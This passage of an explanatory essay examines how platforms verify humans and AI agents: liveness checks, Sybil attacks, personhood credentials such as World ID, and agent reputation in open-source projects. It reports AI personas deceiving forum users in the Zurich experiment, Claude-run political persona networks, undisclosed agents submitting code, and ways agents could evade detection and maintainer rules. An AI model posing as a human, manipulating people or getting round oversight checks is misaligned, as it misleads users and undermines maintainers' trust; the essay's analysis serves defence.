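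Rechecks of this kind need stored face data. A platform that keeps no biometric data, or asks only for a wave of the hand, can later tell that a living person is present, but not whether it is the same person. I don't see how a platform using these methods can fully protect privacy and also fully confirm that the same person still runs the account.

### Objections from users

Reddit's announcement angered some users. The Mastodon account nixCraft told followers that Reddit users would soon have to prove they were human with ID, and added, "I am not giving you any ID." This was inaccurate, because the plan treated ID documents as a last resort except in countries that require them. In the passage nixCraft quoted, Reddit also promised that no system would reveal a user's real identity to Reddit, or their username and activity to a third party.

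That promise addresses the fear that Reddit will connect a name to a posting history, but users must still trust the outside company with whatever they submit. Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian wrote, in a post reproduced in Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*, that something had to be done about fake accounts but that he didn't know "how to sell face-scanning to redditors".

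The reaction was stronger in December 2026, when Reddit extended its age checks, a separate programme intended to restrict what teenagers see. *Reddit users fume at new age verification enforcement* (Sanders, 2026) reports that many users were considering deleting their accounts if they had to provide a government ID. They also objected to Reddit's partner, Persona, which had faced criticism over its handling of private data. Reddit replied that the vast majority of users would not need to verify their age.

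It gave much the same reply about the human checks, which it said would be rare. This is a fair answer to people who thought everyone would have to be scanned. But the imaginary detector wrongly flagged 19,400 people, though they were only 2 per cent of the platform's human users, and the rarity of the checks doesn't help those among them who can't pass.

Recovering an account after failing a check can be very hard. A user writing on the press-release site ExpertClick says that Facebook suspended their account soon after they invited a friend, and would accept only a video selfie, not a document, to restore it. Facebook made the same demand when they opened a new account on a different computer. This is one person's complaint on a site that publishes what its members submit, so it isn't evidence of how common the problem is. Platforms can reduce the harm at fairly little expense by offering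 at least two ways to pass and an appeal to a human.

For some people, sharing an identity document is riskier than sharing a selfie. Kingsbury considered admitting only people who had met a moderator in person or whom other members had vouched for cryptographically. Either requirement would exclude some of the people who need the server most, including those who are closeted, isolated or living under a repressive state. A coding site could ask for documents at less risk to its members, though some of its contributors also have good reasons to use pseudonyms.

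Platforms also have a strong case for acting, because a forum that shuts down is no use to the people whose privacy it protected. Digg, a competitor of Reddit, shut down in March 2026 after failing to contain its bots, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human*.

Meta has tried voluntary verification. *Meta launches new Facebook Verified badge for actual, real humans* (Mat Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company launched Facebook Verified, a selfie-based badge for real people, meant to help against scammers who use AI. People can get the badge without being under suspicion, so agents should make up a smaller share of its holders than of the accounts that passed in the earlier example.

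Writing for the campaign group Clean Up the Internet in *Meta’s new “Facebook Verified” badge*, Babbs and Stewardson (2026) welcome the fact that the badge is free but argue that it falls short of what users should get. They want Ofcom, the British communications regulator, to set objective standards for such schemes. British law provides for a filter that lets users of the largest platforms screen out unverified accounts, and the group asks how robust a scheme must be for the filter to treat its users as verified. If a selfie were enough, an operator could take one to verify an agent's account, and the agent's posts would pass through the filter.

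### Proving that an account is not a person

Moltbook, the social network for agents, has the opposite problem of people posing as bots. It claimed more than 2.5 million bots in March 2026, but Tom's Guide's *From praising us to planning our downfall* found credible evidence that humans ran many of the accounts. Observers called the results "humanslop". People had a reason to pretend, since a post about founding a religion or threatening humanity attracted far more attention if it seemed to come from a machine. Some used the site to promote products and cryptocurrency schemes.

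Moltbook asked that each agent have an owner. The owner told the agent to read a page of instructions, and the agent registered through the site's API. It received a secret key for posting and a link for the owner, who opened the link and claimed the agent by posting a code from an X account.

The claim showed that someone who controlled an X account had accepted the agent, but not that a model wrote the posts. Anyone who held the key could post their own text, and Moltbook would display it under the agent's name.

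A puzzle that only machines can solve would not have closed this gap. If the site had demanded a correct poem in three languages within two seconds, passing would have shown only that a model was available. A person could have used the model to pass the test and then typed the post by hand. No test of ability can rule people out, because they can use software to pass it. A signed record from the company running the model would be better evidence of where the words came from, although the operator could still have dictated them.

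In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li of Tsinghua University looked for signs of human involvement in the timing of posts. The method relies on OpenClaw's heartbeat, a timer that wakes an agent at regular intervals. An agent should therefore post at fairly even intervals unless its owner steps in to prompt it.

Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. For example, two hypothetical accounts might both post every 30 minutes on average. Gaps of 28, 30, 32 and 30 minutes would give the first a coefficient of about 0.05, while gaps of 5, 10, 15 and 90 minutes would give the second about 1.16. Low values suggest an agent running on its timer, high values suggest a human's influence, and values in between are unclear.

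On this basis, the study put the human share at about 54 per cent. After an outage, the accounts with irregular timing tended to come back first, which offers some support for the estimate. They may have had attentive owners who could reconnect them quickly, but such owners don't necessarily write the posts.

The method is clever, but its figure is easy to misread. A slow computer, a failed model or a changed timer can also make an agent's posts irregular. A person can write a week of posts and have a script publish them every half hour, or put talking points in an agent's persona file and never touch it again. Either account would look autonomous. The method needs several posts from each account, so it can't classify one that has posted once. Without a good number of accounts whose authorship is already known, nobody can say how often it mistakes a person's posts for an agent's, or the reverse.

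"Human influence" also ranges from typing every word to telling an agent to post more often, so the study doesn't show that people wrote 54 per cent of Moltbook. In TomWikiAssist's case, a timing test might have detected a message from the operator as a break in the rhythm, but it could not have shown whether he had suggested a topic or sent the finished post.

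## Limiting how many accounts one operator can run

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but its database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each, according to *Hacking Moltbook* by the security company Wiz. Wiz's researchers had found on 31 January 2026 that anyone could read and alter the database. The site did not limit the rate of registration, so a short script could add any number of agents.

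The average is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had. It would be the same if 16,999 owners had one agent each and one owner had the other 1.48 million. The database also counted owner records, not people, and someone with three X accounts could have had three records. Agents registered before anyone claimed them, so some of the 1.5 million may have had no recorded owner, which would make the true ratio of agents to owners lower. Wiz's Gal Nagli concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", and Fortune (2026) repeated the remark. The figures support that for registrations, but they don't show how many of those agents ever posted.

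Running 88 agents becomes a Sybil attack when the operator presents them as separate parties, for example by having them vote for one another's posts.

### Douceur's result

The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a Microsoft Research paper about networks of computers that store copies of one another's files so that losing one machine doesn't destroy the data. If one machine is posing as all the others, every copy can disappear at once.

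In Douceur's model, entities are the real parties and identities are the lasting names they present. Entities know one another only through messages on a shared channel. Every message arrives, and nobody can break the encryption. Honest entities follow the rules and present one identity each, while dishonest ones do whatever their resources allow. These conditions are easier for the defender than those of a real network.

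An honest member then has to decide whether two identities belong to two entities. Without a trusted authority, it can test newcomers itself by setting a task that one entity could not do twice at once, such as solving two hard computational puzzles within a time limit. Douceur proves that this has two weaknesses:

- The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest computer. An attacker with 50 times that computer's resources can therefore pass as 50 members.
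- The member must test everyone simultaneously. Otherwise, an attacker can pass under one name, free up its computer and pass again under the next, as often as it likes.

The member could instead accept anyone whom enough existing members vouch for. But if it requires ten members to vouch, an attacker who already controls ten accepted identities can vouch for any number of new ones. Even a weak attacker can gain extra identities if honest members do their testing at different times. In a network of 1,000 honest members, the attacker could present a different identity to each group of ten and end up with 100 accepted identities.

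To rule out these attacks, all entities would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test everyone at the same time, and more entities would have to vouch for each new identity than there are cheats. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

Liveness checks have the second weakness, because people take them one at a time.

The result does not rule out using a trusted authority, and Douceur points out that many systems implicitly depend on one. A network that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on whoever allocates the addresses, and a site that asks for a phone number relies on phone companies. The proof also addresses whether a platform can be certain of preventing extra accounts, not how much those accounts cost to create. A platform may accept that an operator could create a fiftieth account if doing so would cost the operator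 more than the account could earn.

Later researchers looked for solutions that didn't need a central authority. *On the establishment of distinct identities in overlay networks* describes certificates that test whether identities are distinct by locating computers in the network. This would do little to stop an operator who can rent servers in twenty cities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers by approach and found that about half either proposed certification, as Douceur had, or stated the problem without solving it.

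### What agents change

Running many false personas used to take many workers. Russia's Internet Research Agency employed people to run its accounts during the 2016 American election. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that 1 per cent of Twitter users saw 70 per cent of the agency's content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Operators who saved labour by pasting the same text into many accounts were easier to catch, because detectors look for accounts that behave too much alike.

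Agents let one operator run many distinct personas for little money. The operator can give each account its own personality file and memory, so the account can post for months about the same job, town and bad knee. The average iLands agent costs 23 cents a day to run. At that rate, a hundred personas would cost $23 a day, far less than hiring a hundred writers.

Schroeder and colleagues call a group of such agents a malicious AI swarm if it has persistent identities, works towards shared goals while varying its tone, adapts to people's responses, needs little human oversight and can operate across platforms. They suggest that one adversary could run thousands of personas and make an opinion look more popular than it is. Their paper is a forecast by a large group of specialists, who describe their claims about harm as conditional. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder,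 Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) covers the risks to democracy and development in Africa.

### Experiments, simulations and real campaigns

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the best-known field test of AI personas, using undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview. People on the forum post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. In some of their 1,783 comments, the accounts posed as invented people, including a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, so that the argument could be tailored to them.

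The researchers' draft reported that the comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. That rate came from ordinary users' comments rather than a randomly assigned group, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The researchers said they had read each comment before posting it, so these accounts were less autonomous than an OpenClaw agent. Reddit later said it had detected many of the accounts.

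The forum's moderators complained that the study had manipulated people who had come to discuss personal matters. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have spoiled the test and that the public needed to know how persuasive such accounts could be. Their instructions to the model, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, weakened their case. A university ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit's chief lawyer announced legal demands, and the researchers agreed not to publish.

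The experiment tested whether single comments persuaded people. It did not test the main worry about Sybil attacks, which is that several accounts pretending to agree are more persuasive than one.

Researchers can use simulations to study that kind of coordination without deceiving anyone. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) put agents with a propaganda goal on a simulated social network alongside agents playing ordinary users. Telling the propaganda agents who their teammates were produced nearly as much coordination as letting them deliberate and vote on a plan. The propaganda agents amplified one another's posts, and their messages grew more alike. An operator may therefore need to do very little organising. However, the ordinary users were also language models, and real people may react differently.

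There is less evidence from real campaigns. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on X and Facebook. Claude wrote some of the text and decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. The unlabelled Bluesky accounts that astral100 described are a smaller example. Anthropic could connect the Claude personas to each other because the requests passed through its own systems, whereas a social media platform sees only the accounts.

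### Fees, waiting periods and phone numbers

CoSocial.ca charges $50 a year per account, so a hundred accounts cost $5,000 a year. This deters a spammer who earns $5 per account, but not a fraudster who earns $500. A site can instead ask for a valid credit card without charging it. But *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that virtual card numbers get around this check. Many honest people also have no credit card.

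A waiting period doesn't stop an operator from running many accounts, because the accounts can all age at the same time. An operator who registers 100 accounts on Monday has 100 week-old accounts the next Monday. Such accounts used to sit empty as they aged, which made them easy to spot, but agents can now fill them with plausible posts. Operators who don't want to wait can buy accounts. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground market for account registration was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year in 2022. A waiting period still slows down someone who returns under a new name after a ban.

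GitHub's limit on free accounts is easy to evade, because anyone can get another email address. Phone numbers are somewhat scarcer. X requires a unique one from contributors to Community Notes, its fact-checking scheme, partly to keep out fake accounts. But internet services rent out virtual numbers, so the requirement makes extra accounts more expensive without firmly limiting how many someone can have. It also gives the platform an identifier that can link a person's activity across sites.

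Limits per device or internet address have similar problems. An operator can run each agent on its own rented server, while a family may share one laptop and everyone in a library shares a connection. A strict limit could block the family sooner than the operator.

### Looking at who connects to whom

A platform can also look for fleets by examining how accounts connect to one another. An operator can make 1,000 accounts follow one another in seconds, but getting real people to follow them is harder. If only five links connect the group to the rest of the network, the platform can treat those links as a bottleneck and give the accounts behind it little weight.

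This works best when links are hard to get. On many social networks people follow back out of politeness, and an agent can spend months answering questions and congratulating strangers to collect real followers, which removes the bottleneck. The method can also penalise newcomers and small communities, who may have few links to anyone else for innocent reasons.

Platforms can also compare accounts' behaviour, for example by looking for ones that share the same posts within minutes of one another. Schroeder and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of this kind, with public audits, but accept that genuine grassroots campaigns also produce bursts of posts. A hundred parents may post about a school closure on the same evening. The agents in Orlando and colleagues' simulation became more synchronised as they coordinated, which would make them easier to detect, but an operator who knew this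 could stagger the agents' posts.

Some communities ask members to vouch for newcomers. Adler and colleagues note that vouching can establish that a person exists, but it is harder to show this way that they have joined only once, since someone with two separate circles of friends could get each circle to vouch for a different account. Some schemes begin with "pseudonym parties", where people confirm one another in person. Holding every party at the same moment prevents anyone from attending two and comes close to meeting Douceur's condition of simultaneous testing, but it is inconvenient for people who just want to join a website.

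### A different pseudonym for each site

A personhood credential is issued by the kind of trusted authority that Douceur's result requires, but is designed to keep that authority from learning what people do online. Cryptographers have worked on anonymous credentials since the 1980s. Adler and colleagues, 32 researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and other organisations, named this version and set two requirements for it. Each issuer must give a person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to use it to link the person's activity on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer cooperate.

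Suppose that Maria Keller wants to join a forum that accepts credentials from her government. One way to build the system works like this:

1. Maria shows her passport to a government office. The office checks that nobody has used the passport to get a credential before, then records it as used.
2. Her phone creates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The office adds the public key to its list of valid keys but does not record that it belongs to her. The private key never leaves the phone.
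3. When Maria signs up for the forum, her phone proves that it holds the private key for one of the public keys on the list. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the forum doesn't learn which key is hers.
4. The phone also combines her private key with the forum's name to calculate a string called a nullifier, say 7f3a, and proves that it did the calculation correctly. The forum can't work backwards from the string to the key.
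5. The forum stores 7f3a. If Maria tries to open another account, her phone produces 7f3a again, and the forum can refuse her or count the account towards a limit.

On a marketplace site, the same key combined with a different name might give c21e. Even if the two sites compare their records, they cannot tell from 7f3a and c21e that both belong to the same person. They might still recognise her by her browser, her internet address or the way she writes, which the credential does not hide.

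If the forum allows ten accounts per person, it has to decide whether it should be able to tell which accounts belong to the same person. It could let Maria use 7f3a for all ten, which would link them. Or her phone could include a slot number from 1 to 10 in the calculation and produce a different string for each account. That gives her more privacy, but if the forum bans one account for abuse, it can't find the other nine.

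Maria could still hand her account to an agent. Adler and colleagues expected this and saw some benefit in it, because a site could suspend the credential of a person whose agent caused harm. But a victim who wanted to sue would need another way to find that person.

### World ID and its product for agents

World ID is the largest system of this kind. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the project, formerly called Worldcoin. Its main check uses a device called the Orb, which scans a person's irises to confirm that they haven't enrolled before. Version 4.0, released in April 2026, lets people recover their accounts and replace their keys, and creates a separate proof for each service, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. It also adds a weaker selfie check for less sensitive uses.

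UC Today's *What If You Weren’t Actually There?* reports that the company counts more than 18 million verified people in 160 countries. That is three times the figure it announced in July 2024, but only about one person in 450 worldwide. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) notes that World has struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up.

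World's AgentKit lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an agent, which can show that a unique human stands behind it without revealing who, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. World first released a test version for developers. It later opened AgentKit to individuals, who can connect agents such as OpenClaw, Hermes and Claude Code, Unchained reports. In October, World launched banking tools that include agent verification, according to Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026).

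Exa's *World AgentKit* explains how Exa, a search service for AI programs, limits free searches per person. The operator first registers the address of the agent's digital wallet in AgentBook, a registry on World's blockchain. When the agent requests a search without an account, Exa asks for payment and sends a short challenge. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet, and Exa looks the wallet up in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous number for the person behind it. Each person gets 100 free searches a month, shared among all their agents.

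Exa's limit is well designed because it applies to each person's total use, so nobody gains free searches by creating more agents. World set a similar limit in a test sale of 500 hats, where each verified human could buy only one, no matter how many agents they sent.

Privacy is weaker here than in Maria's case because AgentBook links all of a person's registered wallets to the same number. Any service that looks up two of those wallets can see that their agents have the same owner. Two services could also compare numbers, which separate nullifiers are meant to prevent. This could help a maintainer discover that the agent praising a pull request belongs to the person whose agent wrote it, but it could also link the agent an operator uses to look for work to the one they use to write about their illness.

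AgentKit proves that a verified human once approved the agent's wallet. That person may not know what the agent is doing now, and may have been paid to approve it. Browserbase, which rents out web browsers for agents, tells customers more loosely that AgentKit proves "a real human is behind this agent".

### What a rented credential costs

An operator who wants more accounts than one credential allows can pay to use other people's credentials. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then hand them over to AI. Delegation makes this even easier, because a paid helper could register a stranger's wallet without giving up their own phone.

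Suppose that obtaining one person's credential costs $20 and that a platform lets each person have *k* accounts. Each account then costs 20/*k* dollars. The $20 price is hypothetical but plausible, since CoinDesk reported in 2023 that sellers in China were offering Worldcoin verifications for as little as $30.

| Accounts allowed per person (*k*) | Cost per account | People needed for 1,000 accounts | Cost of 1,000 accounts |
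|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | 1,000 | $20,000 |
| 10 | $2.00 | 100 | $2,000 |
| 100 | $0.20 | 10 | $200 |

With a limit of 100 accounts per person, the credential adds less per account than an average iLands agent's running costs for a day, so it barely matters. With a limit of one, it adds nearly three months' running costs. An operator who wants 1,000 accounts must then also find 1,000 willing people, any of whom might reveal the scheme, while a limit of 100 requires only ten, who could be friends and cousins.

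If a platform accepts credentials from three issuers, one person can get three times as many accounts. If the operator pays $20 for each credential and each credential allows *k* accounts, the cost per account stays at $20/*k*, but the operator needs fewer recruits. Adler and colleagues still prefer several issuers, so that no single organisation can decide who gets to take part.

Suspending every account under a credential when the platform catches one of them makes a high limit less useful to an attacker. Suppose that each account has a 2 per cent chance of being caught in any month, independently of the others. The chance of losing the credential that month is then 1 − 0.98^*k*:

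| Accounts per credential | Chance of losing the credential each month | Average life of the credential | Months of use, added up over all its accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50 months | 50 |
| 10 | 18% | 5.5 months | 55 |
| 100 | 87% | 1.2 months | 115 |

If the platform suspends all of an operator's accounts when it catches one, $20 buys little more than twice as much use under a limit of 100 accounts as under a limit of one. If the platform could suspend only the account it caught, $20 would buy 100 times as much, or 5,000 months. To suspend the accounts together, the platform must be able to see which ones share a credential, so it can't give each account an unlinkable string. It also has to suspend carefully, since an honest person with ten accounts would lose all of them through one mistake.

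Joint suspension doesn't help much against an attack that lasts one afternoon, such as rigging a poll, because the operator succeeds before the platform catches anything. The relevant figure for such an attack is therefore the initial 20/*k*.

Platforms should therefore set different limits for different activities. They should limit votes, ratings and free trials to one per person, however many accounts that person has. For posting, a limit somewhere between three and ten accounts per person would leave room for a work account, a private pseudonym and a few agents, and would keep the cost of each rented account between $2 and about $7. A limit of one would be easier to defend but would make people choose between an account in their professional name and a pseudonym for, say, a support group for alcoholics. AI Digest could ask for an exception for its agents, but the whole group would still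 get one vote.

Short expiry dates make renting credentials more expensive. If credentials expire monthly, the operator has to pay the holders again each month, and some will have lost interest. But honest holders must also renew every month, which is a nuisance if done on a phone and a serious burden if it means travelling to an Orb.

### Iris scans and people without passports

Someone can change a leaked password but not a leaked iris pattern. Adler and colleagues list other objections to biometric systems, including that it is hard to check a scanner for back doors and that error rates may differ between demographic groups. Worldcoin published the Orb's designs, which lets outsiders inspect them but doesn't prove that a particular Orb matches them. Several governments have investigated or restricted Worldcoin's data collection, and some later lifted their restrictions.

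Using existing documents avoids the scan but excludes people who have none. About 850 million people have no official identification, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. A biometric system could in principle include more people, because nearly everyone has irises or fingerprints, but they would also need access to a scanner. A hostile government could keep scanners out of the country or deny credentials to its critics.

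People may also lose the phone that holds their credential. If the issuer has no record of which credential belongs to whom, it can't tell which one to cancel. If it issues another without cancelling the first, people can claim to have lost theirs and collect several. Keeping a record solves this but gives the issuer more data that could leak. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or credentials that expire soon enough for the owner to wait for the next one.

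A platform can make the credential optional and use it only to grant extras, such as a badge or a higher posting limit. This is better than shutting out people who lack the credential, but going without it gets harder as more people adopt it. Once most members of a forum have the badge, readers will start to suspect those without it, and will have trouble telling a refugee with no passport from an agent whose operator wouldn't pay $20.

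## Judging an agent by its record

Someone who can't find out who runs an account can still look at what the account has done. In February 2026 an agent offered its record as a reason to trust it. Kai Gritun, the persona that had been sending code to open-source projects, emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database. According to CSO Online, the agent mentioned "6+ merged PRs [pull requests] on OpenClaw" and wrote that it wanted to work on high-impact projects.

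Lawson also worked for Socket, the security company that published the case. In *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*, Gooding counted 103 pull requests that the account opened in 95 repositories (where projects keep their code) within two weeks of its creation. The projects that merged the undisclosed agent's changes included Nx, a tool for building large programs, and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, which checks JavaScript for common mistakes.

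Socket worried about later attacks on the software supply chain, the packages that other programs are built from. Thousands of programs may install a popular package automatically, so anyone who can change it can reach all of them. A good record makes it easier to change a package, because maintainers tend to review a familiar contributor less closely and may eventually let them publish releases.

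This has already happened with a persona that everyone took for a human. In 2021, an account called Jia Tan began contributing to xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. It became a co-maintainer, and in early 2024, after more than two years of work, it released versions containing a back door. Kai Gritun's record of two weeks is much shorter, and a maintainer can see that from the account's start date. But an agent can also build a record over years, and one operator can run twenty agents at once.

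### What a good record is evidence of

A record can be useful because it indicates skill and because it gives its owner something to lose. Friedman and Resnick (2001) draw this distinction in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* and concentrate on the second use.

A human's record usually helps predict their work and gives them a reason to keep behaving well. Someone who has written good code for three years will probably write decent code next week, because the skill stays with the person. They also spent three years building the record and would not want to waste it. Neither inference is certain, as Jia Tan showed, and human accounts can be stolen or sold.

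An agent's skill and its operator's motives can change independently. If the operator replaces the model, the old patches are little evidence of the new model's quality, but the operator still has a reputation to protect and so a reason to check its work. If the operator sells the account, the agent may be just as skilled under a buyer who wants to misuse its name.

The agent's name is also easier to replace than a human's. If Kai Gritun's operator had lost the account, they could have built a similar record in another two weeks, so they had only about two weeks of work to lose by misbehaving.

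Nie and colleagues want agents to have lasting identities so that others can judge them by their records. They also want agents to keep changing after release and to pass on what they learn to new copies. These aims conflict because the more an agent changes, the less others can learn about it from its early work, and a new copy has the skills without having done any of the work.

### Which changes should reset trust

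An agent may update its memory several times a day, so few projects could treat every edit as a new identity. A project's response to an edit should depend on which part of the old evidence the edit affects.

| Change | What the old record still supports | Sensible response | How an outsider might learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | The operator's reliability | Review the next patches as closely as a newcomer's | The operator announces it, or notes in the commits name a different tool |
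| Rewritten instructions | Coding skill, but not conduct | Check again that the agent keeps to its task and discloses what it is | The operator publishes the file |
| Lost or edited memory | General skill, but not knowledge of the project | Expect old mistakes to return | The agent repeats a question or an error |
| Copy under another account | The skill of the original | Start the new account from nothing | Usually there is no way |
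| Account sold or stolen | Almost nothing | Withdraw any special access | The old owner gives notice, or the login and contact details change |

The operator may not know about every change to an agent's instructions. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* reports that MJ Rathbun's instruction file, which told the agent to "Champion Free Speech", kept OpenClaw's standard text inviting the agent to revise the file.

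Commits sometimes contain clues about the software that produced them. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) searched commits for co-author lines, agents' email addresses and footers such as "Generated with Claude Code". A maintainer can look for the same traces, and a sudden switch from one tool's footer to another's is worth asking about. But a footer may name the tool without naming the model, and an operator can delete it.

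A public change log would be better. The operator could list the date of each model change and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the instruction file, which would change whenever the file did. A project could require such a log from any agent it gives special access. The log would still depend on the operator's honesty, because a fingerprint doesn't prove that the agent is running on that file, but it would at least make a false statement easier to point to later.

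### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

An agent's bad record matters only if the agent can't easily get rid of it. Friedman and Resnick studied what happens when anyone can take a new name for free.

In the model, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheater gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can look up the history of a name. In each round, some players leave for good and newcomers replace them.

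Cooperation can last when players have permanent names. Players cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round, so a cheat gains a point but loses the others' cooperation in the next round. If new names are free, a cheat avoids this punishment by returning as a newcomer.

One remedy is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who must accept it and cooperate anyway. A cheat who takes a new name has to go through this again, and must lose at least as much by it as cheating gained. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players must cheat newcomers in about 58 per cent of their meetings, according to the paper's formula for a large population with very few mistakes. The average payoff falls from 1 point to about 0.95.

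The loss is small on average, but it falls mainly on newcomers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. The community can't excuse the mistakes, because every cheat would then claim to have made one. Maintainers face the same problem when an operator says "the model malfunctioned."

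Dues can be ordinary inconveniences. In the paper's eBay example, a seller ships to an established buyer at once but waits for a newcomer's cheque to clear. On GitHub, a slow and suspicious first review serves as dues.

Suppose a trusted name brings an agent's operator $10 a month, and the operator can make $100 once by hiding an advertisement in a project. The project then bans the name. New names are free, but each one earns nothing during a probation period.

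An operator with one name loses $10 for every month of probation, so ten months cancel out the gain from cheating. The operator can reduce that loss by preparing a spare name, which can go through probation while the operator still earns under the first. The only extra expense is running a second agent, which comes to about $70 over ten months at the 23 cents a day that an average iLands agent uses.

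| Probation | Cost of a new name, without a spare | Cost of a new name, with a spare | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 5 months | $50 | $35 | $50 |
| 10 months | $100 | $70 | $100 |
| 15 months | $150 | $105 | $150 |

Cheating pays whenever a new name costs less than $100. Ten months of probation is just enough to remove the gain for an operator without a spare name, but an operator who has one would still make $30. Deterring both takes more than 14 months, which costs each honest newcomer over $140. Cheap agents therefore make the problem worse for all newcomers, human or not.

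A project could charge for names instead, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee large enough to deter the rich keeps out the poor. They preferred to give each person one unchangeable pseudonym per community, an idea similar to the later personhood credential. An operator then couldn't shed a bad record by registering again. The scheme wouldn't help when an operator changes an agent's model, because the name and the operator would both stay the same.

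### How often projects accept agents' code

Acceptance rates for agents' pull requests vary widely. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8 per cent of pull requests made with an agent, against 91.0 per cent of those written by humans. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) compared five products and found average acceptance rates ranging from 83 per cent for OpenAI's Codex to 45 per cent for GitHub's Copilot. Projects accepted documentation more often than most other kinds of work.

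Overall acceptance rates can mislead because some projects accept nearly everything. Barrak and colleagues studied 349,156 pull requests from between January 2025 and May 2026 that changed infrastructure code, which sets up servers and networks. They separated agents that disclosed themselves from "silent" ones, whose work was submitted under a developer's account (or occasionally a bot's) but had traces of an agent in the commits.

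| Who made the pull request | Median lines changed | Merged overall | Difference from humans in the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, with no trace of an agent | 71 | 78.9% | – |
| Silent agent | 302 | 87.4% | 4.0 points lower |
| Disclosed agent | 247 | 76.3% | 10.4 points lower |
| Conventional bot | 26 | 51.8% | 29.9 points lower |

Silent agents have the highest overall merge rate but do worse than humans within the same repository. Their overall rate is high because people use them mostly in projects that merge a large share of pull requests anyway. Humans' pull requests were merged 86.2 per cent of the time in repositories with silent agents, and 75.6 per cent elsewhere.

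Copilot's work was merged 86.6 per cent of the time when a developer pushed it and 70.3 per cent when the agent opened the pull request. Part of the gap between silent and disclosed agents may be a penalty for disclosure, but a developer who submits an agent's code may also have read and corrected it first. Claude's rates hardly differed between the two routes. Of the 60 refused agent pull requests the researchers read, only four had been closed with an explicit complaint about AI-generated work, though many had been closed without a reason.

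Agent products that have succeeded in the past also tend to have more of their later work accepted. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster. The acceptance rate rose from 31–37 per cent to 70 per cent as the product's track record in the repository improved. That record covered all of Codex's or Copilot's work, so the study doesn't show that one persona's record predicts anything. The rise could also reflect maintainers' habits more than the quality of the code.

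### What a merge proves

Qi and colleagues tested 30 of the merged fixes by running them. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, three fell short of it, and the other nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The sample is small and covers only speed, which is hard to judge by reading code, but the results suggest that a merge doesn't reliably show that a fix works.

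Some merges involve no outside judgement. In the same study, people merged 306 fixes from agents they had set to work themselves. Most went through within an hour, nearly always without human comment. The owner of wavesurfer.js, an audio library, merged a Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was supposed to save the data for a sound display and reuse it, but it never saved the data for audio that the program had itself decoded.

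Reviews may not add much human judgement either. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agents' pull requests with a recorded review, 57.63 per cent had been reviewed only by other agents, 8.08 per cent only by humans, and the rest by both. Humans probably review more than these figures show, because maintainers may read code without leaving a comment.

A maintainer checking an agent's history should ignore merges in its operator's own projects and look for changes that unconnected people reviewed. It also helps to check whether the projects that accepted these changes later reversed them. A few independently reviewed changes that lasted are better evidence than a long list of other merges.

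### A maintainer's options

Since a record proves so little by itself, a project needs some other rule for unfamiliar contributors.

| Rule | What the project gains | Cost to honest contributors | How an agent could get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human must understand the change | A person who answers for the code | People can't use AI for work beyond their own ability | The agent writes the explanations |
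| Contributors must disclose AI use | A warning about what to check | Their code may face more suspicion | The operator stays silent |
| A trusted member must vouch | Somebody puts their own standing behind the newcomer | People without contacts have to wait | The agent wins a member over with easy fixes |
| Only collaborators may open pull requests | A short queue | Strangers can't submit code | The agent becomes a collaborator first |
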